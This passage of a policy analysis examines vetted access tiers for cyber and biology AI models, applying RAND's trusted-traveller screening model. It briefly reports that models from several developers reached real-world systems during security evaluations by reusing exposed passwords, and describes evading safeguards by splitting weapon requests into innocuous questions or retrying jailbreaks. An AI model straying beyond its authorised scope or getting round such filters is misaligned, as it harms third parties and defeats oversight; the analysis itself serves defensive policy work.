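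Admitted firms also complain about attackers' freedom but draw the opposite conclusion about vetting. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that verified access lets his teams reason about attack paths as deeply as an adversary would. Both views can be right, because verified access can help admitted firms while a slow or narrow program still causes the delay Bianco describes for everyone waiting to join.

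### Who gets to choose

In April OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria for access. Its current rules are looser. One factor is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This factor requires judgement and seems likely to favour large, well-known firms. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that in November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers at first, out of concern that the model could supercharge attacks.

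When a model is this capable and its safeguards are imperfect, its developer probably has to choose who gets access. That choice has commercial effects, since Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that had to wait. It also has political effects, since a foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must pass a review in which the US government takes part. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide who gets access, although Anthropic did not propose that.

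Partners can reduce the unfairness by sharing what they find. According to a Reuters report by Babu, Anthropic included protections in the partners' agreements after partners worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Anthropic later changed the terms, and partners may now share information with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms.

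### How access could leak

Every organisation that joins brings employees, contractors and suppliers whom the developer has never met. The user limits on Anthropic's upper tiers reduce the number of people who could share or lose a login. Defense Access has no default user limit for organisations, and on a Team plan every user gets it.

The illegal resellers the NCSC described show that a market for unauthorised access exists. In Martin's report of its account, the agency does not mention anyone reselling access to a verified tier. But a verified account would presumably sell for more than an ordinary one, so developers should expect people to try to resell verified accounts.

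Outsiders can also benefit from members' access by using the tools that members build. The NCSC said that attackers were using software "originally designed for red teaming", meaning tools that security testers had made for authorised attacks. An AI developer that cancels a testing firm's account can't recall tools the firm has already released. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product that runs on its models, and for now it accepts none that let customers prompt the model. These rules wouldn't stop someone from buying or stealing a tool that works without the model.

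A trustworthy member can also cause harm by accident. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. If AI developers' models can stray out of a test, so can a model used by a nine-person firm, and checking the firm's identity won't prevent that. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a partial remedy, a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. But the customer still has to define that scope correctly. If one of Larkfield's testers enters the wrong range of network addresses, a model that follows the scope exactly will attack someone else's systems.

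## How do AI developers vet life-science researchers?

Anthropic keeps filters running even for approved security testers. OpenAI relies more heavily on vetting for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. It trained the June 2026 version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and used no automatic filter to block answers. Scientists at approved organisations should therefore avoid many of the refusals that make general models hard to use for work on viruses and toxins. But if OpenAI approves the wrong customer, or someone steals an approved login, fewer safeguards remain.

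### From a US launch to worldwide access

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The company restricted only GPT-Rosalind itself and gave everyone a plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and tools.

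In early June OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, built on its general model GPT-5.5, and began accepting organisations from other countries. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) described this worldwide release as a research preview. The preview ended on September 11, when OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind a regular product for eligible organisations anywhere, with published prices from October 5. A version based on GPT-6 followed in the autumn.

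### Who can apply

Most organisations apply for GPT-Rosalind under an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI, but buying a subscription doesn't give them access. OpenAI's guide for applicants, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, says the person applying must have authority to represent the organisation, which OpenAI then verifies. The applicant describes the research and the intended use. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator of the account must still accept the terms and authorise activation.

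Since October 15, OpenAI has offered eligible labs at US universities sponsored access through a separate route, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The scientist who runs the lab, or someone they designate, applies on its behalf. Approval covers only that lab, even if others use the same university's email addresses. The plan excludes the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Labs outside the United States can apply as institutions and pay the published prices, or seek sponsorship if their work is defensive.

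That sponsorship comes from Rosalind Biodefense, a program for developers of tools against epidemics and biological attacks. Buntz (2026) reported its start on May 29 in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI pays for access to the model and helps launch projects such as disease modelling, early detection and screening. Qualified developers anywhere in the world can apply.

On the same day, OpenAI opened an access route for selected US government and allied teams working on public health and biodefence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* mentions Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments for emerging threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development.

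Biodefence is also the field where it is hardest to infer a project's purpose from its questions. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to build GPT-Rosalind into a system for screening mutant enzymes, partly to develop treatments and partly to characterise emerging biological threats. Characterising a threat involves learning what makes it dangerous, which someone planning an attack would also want to know. OpenAI therefore has to judge the project mostly by what it knows about the laboratory.

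OpenAI wants sponsored developers to build products that public-health teams and communities can use, but its guide for applicants bars GPT-Rosalind from customer-facing products. A sponsored developer can presumably use the model to design a screening tool, but the tool can't let its users query the model unless OpenAI makes an exception.

Biologists who need less can apply for a separate tier that lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's ordinary models for life-science work. None of these routes is designed for people working alone, whereas both OpenAI and Anthropic accept individuals in their lower security tiers. OpenAI has a reasonable case for being stricter in biology, since an employer can supervise experiments and take away a login. But the rule also shuts out qualified scientists who are between jobs.

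### What OpenAI checks first

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the June model, the company considers whether an applicant has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field and whether the proposed use is credible before approving access. It also considers whether the applicant has suitable oversight of its research and operations and can control who uses the model.

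Applicants outside government go through business verification and compliance screening in addition to the review of their project. These checks are meant to catch fraudulent applicants and those whom OpenAI could not reliably identify if something went wrong.

Suppose a vaccine institute wants to ask Wybitul's question about viral surface proteins, which a general model may refuse to answer. To get access to GPT-Rosalind, the institute would explain its vaccine project, show who oversees its research and describe how it will limit access to staff who need it. OpenAI would then have much of the information that the question lacks.

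OpenAI wants research with "clear public benefit", but its published criteria don't define the phrase, so some applicants are hard to judge. For example, a company that makes wrinkle injections works with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. One reviewer might see a legitimate medical business, while another might doubt that the cosmetic benefit justifies the risk. European customs offices had the same trouble with the word "serious" and set different thresholds for refusing a trader.

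### Vetting in place of refusal

OpenAI rates both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability but protects them differently. On its widely available flagship models, automated monitors can block an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. OpenAI chose not to use these monitors on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and trained that model to refuse less. It describes trusted access as "the primary safeguard".

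OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests for meaningful help making a biological weapon, and kept GPT-5.5's restrictions on cyberattacks. In principle, the model should therefore answer the dual-use questions that SecureBio reserved for verified researchers, but refuse those that it shouldn't answer for anyone.

The model can detect malicious intent only when a user's requests reveal it. It should refuse to help with a weapon, but it may answer if the user splits the same project into a series of ordinary laboratory questions. A model trained to answer sophisticated questions will probably be easier to misuse in this way. To prevent this, OpenAI relies mostly on reviewing users before it gives them access, so it has little other defence against a malicious user who passes the review.

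There are good reasons to accept this. Approved biologists are likely to ask many questions that look dangerous, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker would often stop them too. Interruptions are especially disruptive during a long analysis, because one blocked step can spoil the rest. OpenAI also knows which organisation is responsible for each account, which should deter some misuse that an anonymous user might attempt.

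Vetting an organisation does little about a stolen login or a malicious employee. Monitoring may reveal either one, but only after the person has the answers. A filter that blocks only the requests nobody should make, such as explicit work on a weapon, would help without bringing back most of the refusals. OpenAI currently relies on training the model to refuse such requests, and a filter would catch some of the requests the model fails to refuse.

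### How much more can the model do?

OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 against GPT-5.5 and, on tests related to misuse, against GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer. The scores in this table come from the June system card.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labwork Bench | Link changes in a real laboratory procedure to their results | 63.2% | 55.8% | Not given |
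| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in unpublished procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| ProtocolQA | Fix mistakes in well-known published procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer obscure practical questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Choose the likely causes and remedies when work with viruses fails | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
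| Protein binding | Pick the one protein in five that really attaches to its target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | Beat a free design tool at writing DNA that certain proteins will bind | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

The gain on Labwork Bench is the clearest sign that approved scientists get something extra. The test draws on procedures that scientists use, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, its purposes range from finding out why an experiment failed to improving one that works. The data are proprietary, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

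TroubleshootingBench matters more for safety. Scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong. This takes practical knowledge that people usually pick up at the bench and that a would-be attacker without laboratory experience would lack. GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 is about 14 of the 156 questions.

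But GPT-Rosalind did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at troubleshooting work with viruses, and OpenAI says it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. OpenAI evidently tried to make the model more useful to drug researchers without improving the skills that worry biosecurity experts most. The gain on TroubleshootingBench suggests that this is hard to do, since virologists and microbiologists helped write that test.

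The gains were smaller on the other tests of scientific usefulness. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5; 21.6% against 20.4% on long analyses of genetic data; and 63.4% against 58.8% on a broad set of research tasks. WinBuzzer's *GPT-Rosalind* (2026) cautions that better scores don't automatically lead to better drugs, and that companies and regulators will look for laboratory results.

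The scores also give little reason to think that GPT-Rosalind knows far more than a general model. GPT-5.5 Pro did better on four of the six tests OpenAI used to judge the risk of misuse. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 refused any questions. If it did, and the refusals counted as wrong answers, part of GPT-Rosalind's lead would come from refusing less often. To a scientist who keeps running into refusals, that difference may matter more than a few points on a test. It would be just as useful to an attacker, and the vetting mainly has to guard against that.

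The case for strict vetting will get stronger as the models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) covers several new biological tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter human cells through ACE2, a protein on the cell surface. A model that is good at such questions could help vaccine makers anticipate new variants, but it could also help someone design a new variant.

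### What customers promise, and what OpenAI can do

OpenAI approves each organisation that gets GPT-Rosalind, but an administrator at the organisation decides which colleagues can use it. The organisation must limit the model to authorised staff with a legitimate need and give each of them no more access than the job requires. It must also train new users, guard against misuse by employees and remove people who no longer need the model.

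OpenAI advises large organisations to turn GPT-Rosalind off for ordinary members and on for a special group. But an employee with two roles can use the model if either role allows it, so an administrator who sees that access is off for one role can easily miss that the other allows it.

Access covers internal work only. If the vaccine institute works with a university in another country, the institute's staff can't lend their logins to the university's scientists or connect them to the model through a shared tool. The university would probably have to apply separately. This restriction protects against access spreading to people nobody has vetted, but it fits poorly with a field where several institutions often run one project.

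After approval, OpenAI watches for signs of weapons work, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and use that doesn't match the approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers, information about the account or organisation, what the customer tells it and, where available, review by specialists. It also tries to detect when a customer neglects its security or changes who uses the model. The June system card says the review depends on how the customer has set up the model and on what OpenAI can see, so some customers may get closer attention than others.

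OpenAI can compare a company's requests with its approved purpose. If a company that said it was developing cancer drugs starts asking how a bird virus might spread between mammals, a reviewer has good reason to ask why. The comparison is much less useful for a large drug company that works on vaccines, toxins and infectious diseases, because almost any biological question could fit its purpose. OpenAI could approve individual projects at such companies, but it would then have more applications to review.

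If OpenAI is worried about a customer, it can monitor them more closely, ask for information, narrow their access, demand better security or revoke access. Having milder responses than revoking access should make it easier to act on weak evidence. The system card doesn't set out which problems lead to which response.

### Discovery and Research

OpenAI has since divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reading literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the existing 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for what OpenAI calls "frontier biological work" and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Discovery customers need a further review to move up to Research.

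With the split, a lab that wants help with a gene-sequencing analysis no longer has to qualify for the most powerful model, and OpenAI takes less risk when it accepts an applicant it is less sure about. It can also see how a customer behaves in Discovery before considering an application for Research. In large corporate accounts, OpenAI keeps the newest model off for the first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on.

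However, OpenAI is less strict in monitoring the customers who have the most capable model. As with customs inspections, finding less misuse in Research than in Discovery would therefore not by itself show that the extra vetting had worked.

### Anthropic, Google and the specialised tools

Anthropic also offers vetted life-science customers fewer restrictions. It does this by changing the safeguards around a general model, as with Claude Mythos 5.1, whereas OpenAI trained a separate model for biologists.

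Both methods let scientists get answers that the public can't, but safeguards outside the model are easier to adjust. A developer could allow toxicology questions from one customer and virology questions from another without retraining the model. If a type of misuse appeared, the developer could tighten the safeguard for everyone the same day. To restrict a model trained to answer such questions, the developer has to retrain it, move customers to another version or add safeguards on top, as OpenAI has done for Discovery. Training does have an advantage for scientists, since a filter with little information about a project may block a harmless request that the model would have answered.

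Several companies also sell products for scientists, but these are separate from exemptions from biology safeguards, so the model may still refuse a customer's biology questions. *No. 024* (Torres, 2026) describes an Anthropic plan from August that offers up to 10,000 free or cheap places to academic and nonprofit researchers. Eligibility depends on where they work, and the plan includes connections to scientific databases. Google released its own research product, Co-Scientist, the same month. OpenAI makes the distinction explicit by letting anyone use its Rosalind Workbench, a set of tools for examining biological data, without access to GPT-Rosalind.

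WinBuzzer describes a wider move towards controlled research environments and gives Microsoft Discovery as another example. Such an environment can keep a company's data private and its work organised, but that is different from checking whether the company should have access to dangerous knowledge.

Some specialised tools are free for anyone to download, so their makers cannot vet users. One of them, Ledidi, beat GPT-Rosalind about six times out of seven in OpenAI's DNA design test. An expert with bad intentions might therefore gain little from GPT-Rosalind for that task. A less experienced person would gain more, because the model can suggest which tool to use, run it and explain the results. Vetting can limit access to that help even though the tools are free.

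### The missing numbers

OpenAI has named some of the organisations that use GPT-Rosalind, but neither the June system card nor the guide for applicants reports how many OpenAI has approved or refused, or how often it has narrowed or revoked a customer's access. The security programs don't report these figures either. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards for the June model were sufficient, but outsiders have no record of decisions to check that conclusion against.

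A single refusal rate wouldn't show much about how well the vetting works. If OpenAI turned away half its applicants, it might be catching many bad ones or rejecting many small laboratories with poor paperwork. Separate rates for companies, universities and governments would be more useful, along with the main reasons for refusal and the number of applicants who succeeded on a second attempt. If most refused universities got in after improving their account security, OpenAI would mainly be testing their IT departments.

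Figures on revocation would need similar detail, because a lab might lose access when its administrator leaves old accounts open or when one of its scientists tries to build a weapon. OpenAI could publish totals for each kind of case without naming customers or revealing what triggered the review. It has reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but a yearly count of labs that lost access through administrative carelessness wouldn't help them much.

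## Can a trusted tier reduce harm if attackers can join it?

A trusted tier can reduce total harm even when some attackers join it, as long as the effort saved on members goes into checking everyone else more closely. RAND, a US research organisation, showed this for airports in 2011 with a simple model. The benefit depends on many honest people joining and few attackers getting in. It is harder to achieve in AI, where an approved attacker may do far more damage than an unapproved one.

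### Moving effort from one line to the other

In 2011 US airports still screened nearly all passengers the same way. Under a trusted-traveller program, passengers who pass a background check get lighter screening, and many people feared that terrorists would apply. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, asked whether such a program could make flying safer even if they did. In their model, the airport's total screening effort stays the same, so any effort that officers save on members goes to the other passengers.

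They linked screening effort to results with a formula from search theory. The chance of detecting an attacker is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the screening effort per person and e is about 2.718. Each additional minute of searching therefore adds less to the chance of detection than the minute before.

Suppose that officers now catch 60% of attackers and that half of all travellers are members. If officers halve the effort they spend on each member and shift the rest to the ordinary line, they will catch about 37% of attackers in the trusted line and 75% in the ordinary one. The airport is then safer if all the attackers stay in the ordinary line, but much less safe if they all join the program.

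In real screening, detection improves less smoothly than this. A new scanner improves it in one jump, and an extra officer with nothing to do doesn't improve it at all. A large bomb is also easier to find than a small one. RAND had no reliable public figures on the share of attackers officers catch, so it tried starting rates from 40% to 95%.

### Three routes of abuse

RAND considers three ways to abuse the trusted line. An attacker can join the program, trick or coerce an honest member into carrying the weapon, or recruit someone who is already a member. Members can also turn to terrorism on their own.

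A background check works only against attackers who apply, so it can't stop one who dupes an honest member. In 1986, for example, Israeli security officers at Heathrow found a bomb in the bag of a pregnant woman who said her fiancé had packed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*.

Drug smugglers have done the same to members of SENTRI, a US program that lets approved drivers cross from Mexico with fewer checks. KUT's *El Paso Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler* describes a gang that used a corrupt locksmith to copy members' car keys. The gang hid marijuana in the cars at night in Mexico and collected it in Texas the next morning. One teacher spent more than a month in jail before FBI agents explained the scheme in court and prosecutors dropped the charges. KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across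 San Diego Border* reports that smugglers near San Diego stuck magnetic containers under members' cars.

Because members can be duped or coerced, RAND's model keeps a minimum level of screening for them, set at 25% of what everyone received before the program, a figure RAND admits is arbitrary. The minimum also limits the damage an attacker can do, since someone who expects no search can bring a weapon of any size. Such checks do catch people, as San Diego Reader's *SENTRI pass holder caught with $1M in methamphetamine* shows. Officers picked out an approved driver during routine screening, and a scan of the car led them to almost 54 pounds of the drug.

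In AI, the closest equivalent to a duped traveller is a member whose login someone has stolen. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), its security program kept minimum safeguards in May 2026 that blocked even approved defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no filter to block answers as the model wrote them, and relied on the model's own refusals as its minimum safeguard.

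A developer can also set the minimum by subject. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the benchmark behind SecureBio's tests, suggests that developers could keep restrictions on the pathogens and toxins with the most serious consequences, even for verified scientists.

Members may become threats after joining, so RAND suggests checking them again once or twice a year, partly at random. A terrorist who could count on six months or more of trusted status would have time to plan an attack. The repeat checks could double or triple the cost per member. PreCheck, the trusted-traveller program that US airports later adopted, approved applicants for five years.

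### Counting the attackers who get through

The model needs four quantities:

- r₀, the screening effort per person before the program starts
- f, the share of ordinary travellers whom the program accepts
- c, the share by which officers cut their effort on each member
- a, the share of attackers whom the program accepts

Officers now apply an effort of r₀(1 − c) to each member and divide the c × r₀ saved per member among the other travellers. There are f members for every 1 − f others, so each of the others receives an extra c × r₀ × f/(1 − f), for a total effort of r₀(1 + cf/(1 − f)).

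An attacker gets through with probability e^(−effort). Out of 100 attackers, the number who succeed is therefore:

100 × [a × e^(−r₀(1 − c)) + (1 − a) × e^(−r₀(1 + cf/(1 − f)))]

In one example, an airport catches 80% of attackers, so its screening effort r₀ is about 1.61. Half of the public applies to the program. The background check stops 70% of the attackers who apply but wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants, so 40% of the public joins (f = 0.4). Officers cut their effort on members by 75%, the most that RAND's minimum allows. Effort falls to 0.40 in the trusted line and rises to 2.41 in the ordinary line. An attacker's chance of getting through, previously 20%, is now 67% in the trusted line and 9% in the ordinary one.

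The table shows how many of the 100 attackers succeed in total, depending on how many apply. The second row uses a better check, which stops 90% of attackers and wrongly rejects only 10% of honest applicants.

| Background check | No attackers apply | 5% apply | 25% apply | All apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 70% of attackers | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.3 | 26.3 |
| Stops 90% of attackers | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 13.4 |

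With the weaker check, the program still prevents about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when a quarter of attackers apply. A few attackers get into the trusted line, but officers catch enough additional attackers in the ordinary line to outweigh them. If all the attackers apply, however, the program is worse than having none.

The first three figures in the top row match those of Jackson and colleagues, and the bottom row is within 0.1 of theirs. Their table's heading gives 20% wrongful rejections for the better check, but their notes and results fit 10%. The 26.3 comes from the formula because their table shows results at the best cut for each case. If all attackers apply, the best cut is about 16% and 19.6 get through, which is barely better than 20.

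No airport could adjust its screening that precisely, because nobody knows how many terrorists will apply. RAND therefore advises choosing a program that works better than the old system however much it is allowed to reduce screening, even if another design could do better under ideal conditions.

The formula also implies, though RAND doesn't say so, that reducing members' screening can help only if the program accepts a smaller share of attackers (a) than of ordinary travellers (f). A 75% cut requires a larger gap between the two. With the weaker check, that cut does net harm once the program has accepted about 19% of attackers, which happens when 64% of them apply.

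If a quarter of attackers apply, the better check would reduce the number who get through from 13.3 to 8.9. Stopping more attackers would by itself reduce it to 10.4. Rejecting fewer honest people would by itself reduce it to 11.9, because a larger trusted group frees more effort for everyone else. But a more thorough check may cost applicants more and intrude further on their privacy, so fewer honest people may apply.

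### Getting in without passing the check

Trying to enlarge a trusted group can undermine its vetting. One example is PreCheck, which gives some US air passengers lighter screening. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) started it in 2011, and few passengers used it for the first two years. The number receiving lighter screening rose by about 300% in October 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), after TSA expanded its methods for increasing participation, including an automated risk assessment of every passenger.

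It let through a former member of a domestic terrorist group who had been convicted of murder and explosives offences. The traveller had never applied to PreCheck, and TSA would have rejected an application. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) reports that in June 2014 an officer recognised the traveller from news coverage and told a supervisor, who ordered the officer to take no further action. TSA argued that the intelligence agencies would have put the traveller on a watchlist if they had seen an elevated risk. The Inspector General replied that a passenger who is not on a watchlist is not necessarily low-risk.

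TSA also sent some passengers to the trusted lanes at busy times through a process called managed inclusion. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2015) found that TSA had not tested how secure this process was. GAO reported that TSA later tightened its rules, which cut the number of people receiving lighter screening by 20%.

Such shortcuts fail under the rule about a and f. A program that picks people without vetting them will accept attackers at about the same rate as everyone else, so the benefit disappears no matter how large the program becomes.

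Outsiders have also got into a restricted AI program without applying. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. A security executive told the reporter that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

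Better vetting of applicants doesn't stop attackers from using stolen credentials. In the airport example with the 90% check, a quarter of attackers apply and 8.9 get through. If another 5% of all attackers get into the trusted line with stolen credentials, the total rises to 11.9. Past a certain point, a developer will gain more from securing members' accounts and its own contractors than from examining applicants more closely.

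### When an approved attacker can do more damage

RAND assumes that a successful attack does the same harm whichever line the attacker used. That is reasonable for airports, where members still go through some screening, but less reasonable for AI, where an approved attacker may obtain a working exploit.

Suppose that each successful attack in the trusted tier does three times as much harm as one in the general tier, and that everything else in the airport example stays the same. Without a program, the total harm is 20. With the 70% check, it falls to 11.8 if 5% of attackers apply but rises to 23.3 if 25% do. In the second case, even the best cut, about 38%, leaves the harm at 20.6, which is still worse than having no program.

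The program can also accept fewer attackers before it does net harm. At a 75% cut, the limit is now about 6% of attackers, down from 19%. The 90% check still works when a quarter of attackers apply, with a total harm of 12.3, but not when all of them apply, which raises total harm to 26.8.

Nobody has measured the multiplier, and it surely differs between kinds of work. It may be close to one for help with malware analysis, but it could be very large for help with making a virus more dangerous. If it were a hundred, the program in this example would have to accept no more than about one attacker in 600.

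A developer can lower the multiplier by limiting what members receive, as Anthropic does with its code-scanning service. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model, because they can then steer it towards harmful uses.

The quality of the existing safeguards also matters. With equal harm in both tiers and a 75% cut, an airport that already catches 95% of attackers can accept only about 8% of them into its trusted tier, compared with 19% at the airport that catches 80%. A developer whose general tier already stops nearly every attacker has little to gain from shifting effort between tiers, and more to lose by relaxing its checks on members.

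### Where the freed effort goes

These gains happen only if the freed effort goes to screening people outside the program. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) calls this a requirement. If an airport cut its screening of members by 75% without screening others more, the number of attackers getting through with the 70% check would rise from 20 to 23.5 when a quarter of them apply. Every attacker the program accepted would increase the number getting through.

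It is not obvious what effort a trusted tier would free in AI. Airport officers have limited time, but software can check every request in both tiers, and loosening a filter for members doesn't make it work better for anyone else. The people who review flagged requests do have limited time, though. Honest users also have limited patience with refusals, which restricts how strict a general tier can be. If security researchers have another way to get their work done, the developer can refuse more in the general tier without driving them away.

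OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 looked somewhat like this. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to hinder honest users more than it ultimately wanted, and planned to widen defenders' access later through Daybreak Blue. However, it said it had tightened the safeguards because of the model's high capability, so it might have done the same without a verified tier. Blue members also got no lasting relief from the safeguards on the best model.

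A developer might neglect the general tier's safeguards to put more effort into vetting users, and it would then lose the benefit that RAND's model predicts. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI in April as focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who can use them.

The size of the tier matters for the same reason. Suppose members account for only 1% of the checking work, the other numbers are the same as in the airport example, and harm is equal in both tiers. Even if no attackers join, the number who get through falls only from 20 to 19.8. Accepting about one attacker in 200 into the tier would cancel that gain.

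Members could still be a tiny share of a developer's users but account for a large share of its work checking requests. Air travel has a similar pattern. RAND estimates that the 500,000 to 800,000 most frequent flyers make about 10% of US air trips, while a program would need 10 to 17 million members to cover half of all trips. Security professionals may send a large share of the requests that cyber filters flag. Developers can measure this from their own records before deciding how large a tier to build.

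Another approach would protect the general tier without needing freed effort. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes training a model so that its developer can serve some users a version without a particular dual-use capability. A user whose version knows little virology can't get much help with a virus by rephrasing the question. The paper tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters, but its more realistic test, which covered virology and cybersecurity, used a model of 800 million. Large commercial models may be harder to divide this way.

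### How attackers respond

The model treats attackers' choices as fixed, but attackers can see which tier has lighter checks. In the 80% example, joining the verified tier raises an attacker's chance of success from 9% to 67%. An attacker who knows this has a strong reason to apply, so relying on the 5% column would be rash. Making the general tier stricter or the verified tier more permissive will attract more attackers to the verified tier.

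A developer can discourage attackers from applying by making applications risky. RAND suggests that interviews, and the arrest of some terrorists who apply, could have this effect, although demanding procedures might also put off honest people. Attackers may risk very little by failing an AI developer's check. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If a check had the same 70% chance of stopping an attacker on each application, about two-thirds of attackers would get in within three tries. With a quarter of attackers applying, the number who succeed would rise from 13.3 to 18.5. Real checks should do better if reviewers compare each application with earlier ones.

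Other attackers will avoid the developer. RAND treats its results as the best case because terrorists who face better screening may choose another target. Attackers seeking help from AI can similarly use another company's model or an open-weight one, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges. A stricter general tier may therefore reduce misuse of one company's model by more than it reduces attacks. Approving an attacker also adds less harm if a free model would have helped them almost as much.

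AI users can also try again after a refusal, whereas an attacker caught at an airport usually can't. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's safeguards on Fable stopped every offensive cyber task in plain tests, but 5.4% of attacks succeeded when automated attackers had 400 turns and could rewind after a block. In the airport example, 9% of attackers get through the ordinary line on each attempt. If being caught had no consequences and each attempt were independent, about 85% would get through within twenty attempts.

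Catching someone therefore has to affect their later access. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. A determined attacker can open a new account, but replacing a verified account is harder because it means passing the check again. The threat of losing access should therefore deter members more than other users. RAND's model leaves out this advantage.

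The least certain numbers are the error rates of the vetting. RAND found no agreement on how well different background checks identify dangerous people, so it assumed three levels of quality. Customs data such as CTPAT's incident counts can't supply these rates because they don't show how many bad applicants the agency accepted. *BioTIER* points out that AI developers face the added difficulty of verifying a person's intent as well as their identity. A developer can't know which row of the table applies to it until it has tested its own check.

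### Where a tier makes sense

Mainly defensive security work comes closest to the favourable case. Many honest people need help with it, their requests probably cause a good share of the false alarms, and attackers can already get some of the same help elsewhere. A developer could substantially relax its filters on this work for users who pass a moderate check, if it kept the general tier strict.

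Few people have a legitimate need for help with the most dangerous biology, so vetting them frees little effort, and a single successful misuse could do enormous harm. Adding more members wouldn't make up for a mistaken approval. A developer should either keep the minimum safeguards so strict that even approved scientists get refusals, or admit a few institutions it knows well and accept that the tier will support their research but won't make misuse less likely.

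Helping honest users can justify a tier even when the formula shows no reduction in harm. RAND likewise leaves out the time that trusted travellers save. But a developer relying on this argument should say so openly and estimate how much extra misuse it is accepting.

A trusted-customer program also has to be prepared for an approved member to carry out an attack. Jackson and colleagues warn that a trusted-traveller program may not survive the political reaction to such an attack, even if it has prevented several others. There would be a record of the attacker's approval, but it would be hard to prove that the program had prevented other attacks.

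## What should an applicant have to prove?

A verified tier reduces harm only if it keeps out most attackers, which depends largely on what applicants have to prove. Applicants make claims about who they are, which organisation backs them, why they want access, and whether they can keep other people from using it. A developer can find evidence for each claim, but no document shows what someone intends to do. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have checked customers in similar ways for well over a decade, but published tests still don't show how often they approve the wrong people.

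### Four claims and their evidence

Identity is the easiest claim to check. A photo ID combined with a live selfie or a video call shows that a real person matches a document. Checking names against watchlists adds less. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) points out that most countries have no sanctions list of their own and that shared names produce false matches, especially in non-Latin scripts. An attacker can also use a stolen document or pay someone with a clean record to apply. Identity doesn't establish intent either, since a person planning a first crime can have a genuine passport and no record. But verifying identity lets the developer find the person later and recognise them if they reapply after a ban.

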